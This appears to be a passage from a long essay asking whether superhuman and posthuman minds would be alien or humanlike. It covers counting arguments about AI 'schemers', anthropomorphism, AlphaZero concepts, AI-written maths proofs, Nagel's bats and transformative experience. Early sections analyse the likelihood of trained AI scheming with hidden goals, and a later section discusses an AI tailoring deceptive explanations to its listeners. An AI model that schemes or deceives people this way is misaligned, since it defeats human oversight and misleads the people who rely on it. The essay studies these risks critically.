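The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to defend the principle by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. In the example of the four methods, the method explains the goal, so his rule would favour 1/2 over 1/1,000. But the choice of method also has an explanation, such as what each one costs and who has the money, and a forecaster who knows that explanation no longer needs the principle.

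In one reply to Belrose and Pope, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that they should have counted programs instead of functions. Only one function continues a straight line, but a huge number of programs compute it, because you can always add instructions that do nothing. Counting programs favours simple patterns and correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. Hubinger thinks a count of this kind can still support the worry about schemers. A critic asked how he could do such a count when nobody understands well enough how a network's internal settings produce its behaviour. He answered that he uses the most realistic simplified model he can reason about.

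Hubinger's correction is sound, but it makes the argument's conclusion depend on how much more weight a forecaster gives to simpler minds. Those weights must also account for the training data, because human values may be very complicated to describe from scratch but much easier to learn from a large body of human writing.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so people should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled", but defends it with an example. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. This seems right, but restaurants close if nobody eats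 in them, so the number of Chinese restaurants is evidence of what people in that city like to eat. The number of possible minds of a given kind doesn't depend on demand in this way. Carlsmith's other example is harder to dismiss. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and you know nothing else, you shouldn't be at all confident that it is Mortimer Snodgrass, even though nobody chose the murderer at random. A count can be a reasonable starting point when there is an obvious unit to count, such as a person, but there is no obvious unit for counting possible minds.

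A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay brought up an experiment that fully supports neither side. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which it had to collect a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned the simple strategy of running to the right, which its makers hadn't wanted, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. The AI then learned the strategy its makers wanted, although a vast number of strange strategies would also have fitted the new games.

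Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their parody can't support a figure that low, because it weakens only one reason to expect schemers, and Carlsmith points out that he had given others. He says those reasons also rely partly on the variety of goals a schemer could have, but don't simply repeat the counting argument. Similarly, even if a counting argument fails to show that a superhuman mind would be unlike ours, such a mind might still be very strange because of how people build it.

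### If humans are not special

The example of Copernicus gives little support to presuming difference. Once astronomers stopped thinking of the Earth as the centre of the universe, they became more willing to suppose that other worlds were like it. When Galileo argued that the moon has mountains, he assumed that light and shadow work there as they do on Earth. Similarly, someone can accept the first premise, that humans are not the standard for minds, and still think that humans are fairly ordinary minds and that much of what is true of them is true of minds in general.

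There is even a way to put a number on this. Suppose you have no idea how common some trait is among minds, so that you consider every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The first mind you examine has the trait. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next one has it is

(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

where it was 1/2 before you looked. This calculation deserves no more trust than the count of possible minds. It treats frequencies as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again, and it treats human minds as a random sample. Humans didn't find themselves by sampling. Any mind that asks this question must be able to ask questions, so it will always find that the first mind it examines can do so. Still, someone who thinks that rejecting anthropocentrism makes strange minds likely has to explain why it doesn't make familiar ones likely by the same sort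 of reasoning.

People who study animals have long argued about this. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for a refusal to see human-like traits in other animals, or animal-like traits in people. He complained about scientists who called a kiss between chimpanzees "mouth-to-mouth contact". He argued that when two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that similar mental processes produce the behaviour in both. Otherwise evolution must have arrived at the same behaviour twice.

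De Waal's argument depends on common ancestry, and an AI shares no ancestors with chimpanzees or people. A language model learns much of its behaviour from human writing, but it can learn the behaviour without acquiring whatever caused it in people. The argument therefore applies well to an uploaded brain and rather badly to other machines, though his warning about the opposite error applies to all of them.

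The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related error he calls "anthropofabulation". In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he defines it as scoring a nonhuman's performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. He thinks researchers have been very careful not to overrate machines, but much less careful about the human scores they compare them with. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* applies this to four common complaints about neural networks: they need too much data, they are brittle, nobody can see how they work, and they find ways to score well without learning the real solution. People may share all of these faults. A child may learn the word "giraffe" from one picture, but she has already spent years looking at things. Students pass exams in subjects they don't understand, and few people can reliably explain how they recognise a face.

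Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf find a similar double standard in tests of language models. When a person fails a test, psychologists ask whether she lacked the ability or failed for another reason, such as confusing instructions. When a language model fails, researchers tend to infer that it lacks the ability, and when it succeeds, they suspect it used a trick. For example, earlier studies had suggested that language models handled sentences with several nested clauses less reliably than people. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions and practice and the models hadn't. When he gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

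It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume too much likeness. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues that researchers do this when they assume, for instance, that language models must reason in ordinary language, or that tests designed for humans are the right tests for models. The criticism of tests is close to Millière and Rathkopf's. If a test suits humans but not the model, the model may score low despite having the ability, or score high without having it.

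### Who has to prove what

Someone who presumes likeness can argue that humans are the only human-level minds anyone has studied, and that the first superhuman minds will probably come from human brains or human data. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* places the burden of proof on those who presume difference. It objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy to evolution to support their claim that trained AIs will have alien preferences, and that they offer no theory that data could refute. But human origins are evidence only about the traits they pass on, and that evidence weakens the more a system changes afterwards.

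Part of the case for presuming difference is that it may correct a bias. If people imagine even Uncomp as a person without meaning to, deliberately presuming difference might bring them closer to the truth. But nobody knows how large the correction should be, and too large a correction is anthropodenial. Yudkowsky and Soares see some of this danger. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book, warns readers against imagining an AI either as a human who hates them or as a machine that mindlessly misunderstands its orders. They expect it to work in a "new, weird way", but this third picture needs evidence as much as the other two.

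Another argument for presuming difference is practical, since a mistaken belief in likeness could be fatal. But people can demand strong evidence before they trust a superhuman mind with anything important without believing that it is probably alien, just as a regulator can refuse to license a new drug until its maker has shown that it is safe without believing that most new drugs are poisonous. The demand depends on what is at stake, and it would apply to a human-like mind too, since some humans are very dangerous.

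The remaining option is to argue trait by trait, presuming neither similarity nor difference, as Sloman recommended. He wanted people to examine "the many detailed similarities and differences between systems" rather than divide the world into things with and without the essence of mind, which he thought fruitless. Millière and Rathkopf quote Elliott Sober making much the same point about animals: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

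A superhuman successor to today's language models would almost certainly know what jealousy is, because human writing often describes it, but it would have no reason to blush. Whether it would act jealously depends on what its training rewarded, and whether it would feel jealous is a separate question. Each answer depends on specific facts about how the system came to exist, and a general presumption about minds would not have supplied it.

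This method is slower, and it has gaps. Traits that occur together in humans may not occur together in other minds, so a forecaster can't safely infer one from another. She can also consider only the traits she has thought of, and a posthuman might have important traits that nobody has named. If she has no evidence about a trait, she should probably give it a middling probability and not base any plan on it.

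Sometimes she can avoid the question. *An Anthropomorphic AI Dilemma* considers whether a human-level AI would work internally much as people do, in the sense of sharing most of whatever gives humans their abilities, not in the sense of getting angry or enjoying a barefoot walk on a beach. If it does, it could have human talents, run at a computer's speed, and be copied as many times as the hardware allows. If it doesn't, what people know about one another will be little help in steering it. Both possibilities are cause for concern, so the argument doesn't need to presume either one.

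## Whether humans could understand a superhuman mind if it were explained

Suppose a superintelligence that works quite unlike a human mind does something surprising, then answers any question about it honestly and patiently. People might be able to follow its explanations even if nobody could predict all its decisions. Following a reason after the event is easier than predicting the action, because the listener doesn't have to think of the reason first. Vinge's goldfish comparison implies, however, that people still wouldn't understand.

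### The case for general understanding

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Robin Hanson questioned whether minds fall on a single scale of intelligence, with each one baffled by any mind far above it. Theories of language, logic and computation suggested to him a sharp division between systems that can do only a few particular things and general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Goldfish are in the first group, and humans joined the second when they acquired language. Hanson thought that even a rather stupid general system could understand almost anything if somebody explained it in enough detail. He accepted that superhuman minds might require concepts that nobody had developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that no one could explain those concepts to us.

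Damien Sullivan based his argument on the theory of computation. Turing had shown that a single "universal" machine can do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of it and enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can carry out the same steps. In an email headed *Re: The Singularity*, Sullivan wrote, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." People who expect superintelligent AI usually assume that thinking is a kind of computing, and Sullivan found it slightly incoherent for them to also claim that the AI could become intrinsically impossible for people to understand.

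In a longer commentary, Sullivan compared the gap between humans and superhumans to that between an old computer and a new one, rather than that between a wristwatch and a computer. He imagined a being that found our most advanced theorems obvious because they were wired into it. It would be quicker than a human mathematician, but mathematicians had also reached those theorems. He admitted that if he was wrong, he might never know.

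The physicist David Deutsch makes the boldest claim of this kind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. A small change, he argues, can turn a limited system into a universal one. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, but ten digits and the rule that a digit's value depends on its position are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks the human ability to guess at explanations and criticise them became universal in a similar way. In his view, people could use computers to match an AI that merely had more memory or speed. If an AI understood things that people couldn't understand even with such help, part of the world would be inexplicable to us, and he thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural.

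Deutsch's claim is a conjecture, and some of its appeal comes from its resemblance to Turing's theorem. Turing proved his result about a class of machines that he had defined exactly, but nobody has defined the class of all explanations, let alone proved that people can understand them all.

### Problems, mysteries and missing concepts

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which people have some idea how to tackle, and mysteries, which they may never be able to solve. A rat can learn to run complicated mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't acquire the concept of a prime number. Chomsky expects humans to have limits too, since they are also biological organisms. A child can learn a language from a few years of talk because her inborn abilities rule out most of the grammars that would fit what she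 hears. Whatever makes people good at physics might rule out some theories in the same way.

In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't give it a grasp of that property. He argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that human minds are closed to it. People can observe their own experiences through introspection and brain tissue through the senses, but he thought no concept drawn from either source could connect the two. Another kind of mind might find the property simple. If McGinn is right, a superintelligence could explain consciousness correctly and people still wouldn't understand the explanation.

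Daniel Dennett objected that the animals in these comparisons understand neither the questions nor the answers, while people can state the questions whose answers are supposedly beyond them. This weakens the comparison with rats. But there might also be questions that nobody can state, and people wouldn't know they were missing them.

People have often learned concepts their ancestors lacked, such as negative numbers and curved space, but this is limited evidence that they could understand a superhuman mind, because other people invented those concepts. A better test would be whether people can learn concepts that no human invented. In the email discussion by Finney and colleagues, Vinge thought that "the innate flexibility of the human mind" had been enough for past upheavals in technology, but that the next one would very likely be greater, on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee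 and a human.

### Concepts, parts and time

These writers are not all talking about the same obstacle. Someone could fail to understand an explanation for at least three reasons:

- It uses a concept that she can't form, as the rat can't form the concept of a prime.
- It has too many parts for her to hold in mind together. The superhuman that Vinge imagined in his reply to Hanson, which correlates vast amounts of information below the level of consciousness, might have many ideas of this size.
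- It would take her too long. If a mind thinks a million times faster than a person, and she needs to go through one hour of its thinking at her own speed, she will need about 114 years.

Sullivan's argument works best for ideas that are hard because they have many parts. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but most people can do it on paper, because each step involves only a few digits. He admitted that some ideas might have more parts than our memory can hold, but saw this as like the difference between a small computer and a large one. A group can also divide the parts among its members. Hanson argued that individuals can handle only so much complexity but humanity as a whole has no such limit, since groups already understand things that no member does. It's debatable whether a group understands a reason if nobody in it does. But if each engineer can vouch for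 her own part of an aircraft, the group can at least tell whether the aircraft is likely to fly.

Universality doesn't guarantee that people could work through an explanation in a useful amount of time, because Turing's theorem sets no limit on how long the work may take. How much this matters depends on why they want the explanation. It matters more to an official who has to approve a decision by noon than to a historian who can spend 20 years studying it.

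Turing's theorem doesn't supply a missing concept either. A clerk who has never heard of chess could carry out a chess program by hand and, after some centuries, write down a strong move. He would have emulated the computer perfectly without knowing what a bishop is. John Searle made much the same point in 1980 with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. To conclude from Turing's theorem that humans could understand a superhuman mind, Sullivan needs something like Deutsch's further claim that people can always invent or learn the concept that makes sense of the steps.

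### Too long or not quite true

A listener who has every concept she needs might still be unable to get an explanation that is both accurate and short enough to follow. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this will be true of some of a superintelligence's decisions. His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A list of all the facts and the network's weights would be exact, but the listener would learn almost nothing from it. She could follow an explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

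He supports this with a theorem about data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, and he treats producing one as compressing a file without losing information. Not every file can be compressed this way. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter ones, counting the empty string, so at least one ten-digit string can't have a shorter code of its own.

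The theorem is sound, but an explanation doesn't have to let the listener rebuild the system. Suppose the applicant wants to borrow 50 times her income, and the network would refuse her whatever the other 98 facts were. Then the loan size and her income completely explain the decision. They don't explain how the network would decide other people's applications, but she asked only about her own. Yampolskiy's argument is much stronger when a hundred small considerations almost balance. Then an accurate short answer would be that no single fact decided the outcome, which wouldn't help her much.

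Yampolskiy says that an ideal explanation would be a proof that the decision was correct, as when a chess program shows that sacrificing its queen forces checkmate in 12 moves. Such a proof has to cover every reply, which means 177,147 lines of play if the opponent has three legal replies at each of his 11 turns. A chess teacher would instead say that the sacrifice removes the only piece defending the king. Her explanation leaves out nearly everything in the proof, but most pupils would learn more from it.

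He also argues that some concepts would require an IQ above 250, which nobody has ever scored, so nobody could understand them. This is hard to interpret because IQ scores rank people against one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, and there have never been enough people to give such a score a meaning. He further argues that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it can never fully understand a mind with far more. But if fully understanding a mind required having a state for each of its states, people couldn't fully understand one another either.

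His warning about deception is more worrying. Adults tell a small child that a seed from daddy joined an egg from mommy, or that a stork brought the baby. The first story is simplified and the second is false, but the child can't tell them apart by how satisfying they are. An advanced AI could tailor its explanations to what a particular listener would believe. People do something similar unintentionally. In experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated often made up reasons for what they had done.

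One way to check an explanation is to see whether it helps the listener with cases the explainer hasn't discussed. For example, a child who believes that storks bring babies will make bad predictions about pregnant women.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess provides a test of this kind, using ideas that nobody programmed into the machine. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in its internal activity that accompanied particular plans. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, then chose chess positions to illustrate each of these "concepts".

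Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and the other between 2600 and 2700. The study had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept.
2. He saw the same puzzles again, this time with the moves AlphaZero preferred and some of the continuations it had calculated. Nobody explained the concept in words.
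3. He solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

All four players did better after the lesson. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44. These percentages come from a small number of puzzles. They fit 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean that the four together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The smallest gain, six points, would be a single puzzle.

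In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward to provoke a black pawn into advancing, then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the black king. In one continuation, this weakness allowed White to sacrifice his queen and stand better, when the same sacrifice would otherwise lose. After seeing these lines, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained correctly what it achieved. He had found none of AlphaZero's plans in his first four puzzles on this concept, but he found AlphaZero's plan in two of four new ones.

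So a very strong player could understand a superhuman player's reason afterwards, although he couldn't have come up with it. Schut and colleagues describe the knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That is probably true of the concepts they tested, but they chose those concepts partly because another machine could learn them. The study can't show how much of what AlphaZero knows is teachable even to another machine. It also had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

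The lessons didn't always work. One player found AlphaZero's move on a certain concept before the lesson and missed it on a new puzzle afterwards. In their notes on the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters fell back on strategies they knew better, and that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero applies them more freely. If so, the grandmasters mostly lacked a habit of looking in the right place. AlphaZero had combined two familiar ideas, provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen, in an unfamiliar way. The study is good evidence that people can learn new combinations from a machine, but not much evidence about whether they could learn concepts as foreign to us as prime numbers are to a rat.

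### Proofs that people have yet to understand

Mathematics is a harder test, because mathematicians want to know why a result is true as well as whether it is. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

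Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If the check succeeds, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A person can then rely on the result without following any of the proof, provided that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the problem. Mathematicians faced a similar situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Hardly anyone now doubts the theorem, but many mathematicians still feel that the proof doesn't explain why it is true.

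People can also understand a proof that is wrong. In 1993 experts could follow the strategy of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem before one of them found a gap, which took about a year to repair. Checking the proof in Lean would have exposed the gap, but it couldn't have shown what was good about the strategy.

Only part of OpenAI's collection has been formalised in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number of formalised results at 300. It also reports that researchers found explanations and formulas that made no sense, and results that other people had already proved. Several papers have since needed corrections or retractions. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes an expert who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible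 that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

One AI-written manuscript, which people edited to make it easier to read, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros that matter all have a real part of exactly 1/2. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscript contains a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8, though other mathematicians hadn't confirmed it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved this would win "an instant Fields Medal", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. Experts can see at once what the claim means and why it would matter, even if they haven't followed the argument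 for it.

Some of the anger was about understanding. The mathematician Terence Tao shared a statement from a group that called for a return to science centred on human understanding. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, a Romanian news report, says the group called publishing more than 700 files at once a display of power, not scholarship. Tom's Hardware describes a more practical worry, that mathematicians may be unable to build on results if they don't know how the model reached them. A clear proof wouldn't entirely solve this, because it shows why a theorem is true but not why the model tried that approach. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Human mathematicians often leave their false starts out of print too, but their colleagues can ask them about those.

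The manuscripts don't show that AI mathematics is beyond human understanding. People have had little time to study them, there are a great many, and some are badly written, so an expert's failure to follow one may not reflect a limit of the human mind. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results, and there is some reason to expect them to work. Tao, for example, found something interesting in the proof in another AI-generated paper, which he said had inadvertently highlighted a closer link between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit before.

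These results could eventually be better evidence about cognitive closure than goldfish or rats are. Suppose Lean has accepted a clearly written proof and the model is available to answer questions. If experts could still only check the proof line by line after working on it for ten years, they might begin to suspect that they lacked a concept. But they would also have to consider that there might be no short reason why the theorem is true, in which case even a superintelligence couldn't give them a simple explanation.

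## Whether posthuman experience and values can be known in advance

A superhuman mathematician could give people a proof they could check, but it might be unable to tell them what finding the proof was like, if it was like anything.

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, gives the best-known argument that knowledge of what an experience is like is hard to pass on. He holds that an organism has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Most bats find their way by shrieking and listening to the echoes, from which they judge the distance, size, shape and movement of nearby objects about as precisely as we do by sight. No human sense works like this, and we have no reason to suppose it feels like anything we can imagine.

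Nagel says that imagining yourself with webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day tells you only what it would be like for *you* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Even if you could gradually turn into a bat, that wouldn't help you now, because nothing in your present make-up lets you imagine the later stages.

### What the bat argument leaves open

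Nagel's argument about bats concerns grasping their experience, not predicting their behavior. He saw no comparable obstacle to learning how a bat's brain works, and thought that intelligent Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will. He even doubted that an organism's having experience implies anything about how it behaves. A householder can know that the bats in her roof will leave at dusk without knowing what echolocation is like. Similarly, the argument doesn't rule out predicting a posthuman's actions or the outcomes it will bring about. Bostrom accepted Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish only as a point about grasping experience.

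Even about experience, Nagel claimed less than people often suppose. He thought we can form a "schematic" idea of a bat's life, because its body and behaviour suggest that it feels some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. In a footnote he adds that we must take up the bat's point of view even to form an idea of what it is like to be a bat, and if we can take it up only roughly, our idea will be rough. He distinguishes this point from the claim that we cannot know what it is like. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might understand the bat's experience a little better.

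So the difficulty comes in degrees. If uploading preserves experience, a newly uploaded person might be about as easy to imagine as a stranger, while a mind that could divide and merge with others would be much harder. With an artificial mind, the first question is whether it has any experience. Nagel chose bats over wasps because hardly anyone doubts that a fellow mammal has experience, and a machine doesn't have that ancestry. He also thought that analysing the concept of experience was not enough to rule out a robot that behaved like a person but felt nothing.

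Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" ends by proposing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences to beings that can't have them, and do it better than telling a blind person that red is like the sound of a trumpet. Someone blind from birth can learn, for example, that orange looks more like red than like blue, and that nothing looks reddish green. A posthuman could perhaps describe its own sensations to us in the same way. The description would leave something out. If Roden is right that people know little about the fine structure of their own experience, the same might be true of a posthuman, and its description would then be rather coarse.

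### The vampires' recommendation

This gap in knowledge matters most to someone deciding whether to become posthuman. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they would never go back. They can't explain why, because you would have to be a vampire to understand. Their enthusiasm is some evidence, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires, which you don't have when you make the choice.

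In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it. A small example is tasting durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to kissing a dead rat. An experience is personally transformative if it changes your core preferences or your sense of who you are. Becoming a vampire would be both, and Paul argues that becoming a parent is too.

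Such choices are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice. Under that theory, you multiply the value to you of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. If you have eaten pineapple but never durian, you can put a value on having pineapple for breakfast but not durian, so you can't work out which you would enjoy more. Flipping a coin is a reasonable way to choose between fruits, but not to decide whether to stop being human.

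Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, turn this into an argument about enhancement:

1. A choice is rational by the chooser's own values only if she has enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience before having it.
3. Some enhancements would be transformative.
4. So people can't rationally choose those enhancements, in this sense of "rationally".

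Their examples include joining a group mind, having an IQ of 500, and feeling as much empathy for every stranger as for one's own family. They don't want governments to ban such enhancements on this ground, since people are free to have children. But they think the argument is a problem for transhumanists, who advocate becoming posthuman and usually present it as the rational choice.

Critics attack the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several attempts to show that people know more beforehand than Paul allows. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a good guess about how a yellow one tastes. Amy Kind thinks a person with a strong enough imagination could imagine parenthood by scaling up from an evening's babysitting. Nomy Arpaly attributes failures to foresee an experience to imaginations that miss details, such as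 that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. These replies work well for parenthood but are weakest for gaining an entirely new sense, which many posthuman abilities would more closely resemble.

Enhancement might also come in small steps, with a person at each stage able to imagine the next. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about love. Smiling at someone or having coffee with them isn't transformative, but after decades together you may find that you could never have imagined the result. Each enhancement might likewise be an informed choice, even though the person had no idea at the first step where the last would lead.

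### Putting a number on the unknown

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, argues that you can choose rationally whether to have an experience without knowing what it is like. You need to know only how much you might value it and how likely each of those values is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that your present life is worth 50 to you. Reports from people who have become posthuman suggest a 70 per cent chance that you would value the new life at 90 and a 30 per cent chance that you would value it at −60. The expected value of changing is

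0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × (−60) = 45

so you should stay as you are. If the chance of the good result were 80 per cent, the total would be 60, and you should change.

Paul objects that choosing from statistics about other people is inauthentic because it leaves out your own point of view. Pettigrew answers that you consult other people to find out about yourself. If you learned that everyone in a survey had completely different tastes from yours, you would stop relying on it. This seems right, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that other scholars also think testimony can be enough. But Sarah Moss argues that if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, you can't conclude that your own chance is one half until you know you don't belong to a group with a different figure. With an experience this unfamiliar, you may not know which of your traits matter.

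The first person to become posthuman would have no reports from anyone who had already done it. Lyreskog and McKeown compare her position to that of people before the first spaceflights. She could guess at the probabilities, but her answer would be no better than her guesses. People who chose later would have reports. Astronauts consistently report that seeing the Earth from space affected them deeply, but Buzz Aldrin came home to years of alcoholism and felt he had no goal.

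Even when the reports are plentiful, a second problem is how much to count your present values and your future ones if the change alters them. Pettigrew suggests scoring each outcome by a weighted sum of how much you value it now and how much you will value it later. Suppose you now value the posthuman life at 20 and your human life at 50, but your posthuman self would value its life at 100. The human life scores 50 whatever the weights, because staying human wouldn't change your values. The posthuman life scores 60 if both selves count equally, but only 40 if your present self gets three quarters of the weight.

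Pettigrew doesn't claim to know the right weights. Giving more weight to selves that resemble your present one protects you from being overruled by a self very unlike you, but it also makes you too attached to your current values. Long lives make the problem worse. If 10,000 posthuman years followed 40 human ones and every year counted equally, the human years would have less than 0.5% of the weight. Almost any change would then be justified if it produced a long-lived being that was glad of it.

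Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you would become. That is a coherent reason, but as Lyreskog and McKeown point out, it isn't one usually given by advocates of enhancement, who promise that the new life will be better.

### Good for whom?

Nick Bostrom argues in "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" that many people would be better off if they used new technologies to become posthuman, as Sorgner summarises it in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*. Bostrom starts from health, understanding and emotional life, which people already value. Nearly everyone would rather be healthy at 80 than ill, and it would be odd if the benefit stopped at the greatest age humans now reach. Someone who enjoys music might enjoy it more with a better ear. He thinks that such improvements, taken far enough, would lead to lives that are posthuman and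 extremely good.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects the radical kind. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that an objectively larger improvement can be worth less to the person who gets it. People watch sprinters, although any car is faster, because they can imagine running like that themselves. According to Lyreskog and McKeown, Agar thinks experiences far outside the human range would mean less to us because we would be less able to engage with them, and would be worth less than the experiences they replaced. He compares a posthuman that loved its life to the people replaced by aliens in the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, who are content and urge everyone else to join them, though the others still have good reason to run away.

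Agar is openly anthropocentric here because he uses human standards to decide what humans should choose for themselves. He doesn't make the mistake of judging every mind by the human case, and he can agree that a posthuman life is good for a posthuman.

Bostrom's earlier essay "Transhumanist Values" offers a reply based on David Lewis's theory of value. Roughly, something is valuable to you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. A posthuman good could therefore be valuable to you now, even though you can't yet become acquainted with it. Similarly, a five-year-old has no interest in romantic love, but we don't think she would be better off never growing up.

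The child is a good example, but growing up is normal for children, and she will join adults who already know what adult life is like. Lewis's test also faces Paul's problem. If getting acquainted with a posthuman good would change your values, you may no longer be a fair judge of what was good for you before the change. Lyreskog and McKeown instead reply to Agar that people's values vary, and that some people would give up a great deal to step into the unknown, though they add that this doesn't make the choice rational.

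Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman* (2019) goes further than Agar and calls posthumanity an unintelligible concept with no moral force. This is too strong for the more modest goods in Bostrom's argument. Two hundred healthy years is an intelligible idea, and most people can say why they would like them. Vaccari's claim is much more plausible for goods that require abilities nobody has had. We can say that such goods may exist, but we don't know enough about them to weigh them against what we would lose.

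### Would a greater mind find moral truth?

Even if we can't predict what a posthuman will enjoy, we might still hope to predict what it will think is right. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could have almost any goal, however intelligent it is. An older, more hopeful idea is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is really worth doing and do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky held this view as a teenager. In his contribution to the 1998 discussion of Vinge, he admitted that he couldn't work out the ultimate good, and proposed creating minds that could. If those minds exterminated you, he wrote, their reasons would be so compelling that you would agree with them if you had their intelligence. He saw that this assumed "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that if they weren't, he could be "suicidally wrong". He later came to regard the view as a serious mistake.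 In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom called it an error to think that any sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and adopt a worthy goal. He thought this was at most a law of human psychology.

In his 2010 article, Chalmers connected this dispute to an older one between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason helps you get what you want but doesn't determine what you want, so a perfectly rational being could have any values at all. Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, then an intelligence explosion should produce what Chalmers called a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume, though he wasn't certain. He pointed out that a system might be intelligent without being rational, and that Kant's idea of reason may have had morality built into it.

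A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) makes the Humean case more bluntly: people might develop superintelligences from programs for making paperclips, fighting wars, winning at chess or comforting the lonely, and it would be ridiculous to expect them all to end up wanting the same things. This argument is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians also start from different places and still agree about prime numbers. But that comparison doesn't establish the hopeful view, which requires agreement about what to want as well as what is true.

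To conclude that a superintelligence would treat people well, one needs at least four claims:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Discovering them would change what it wants.
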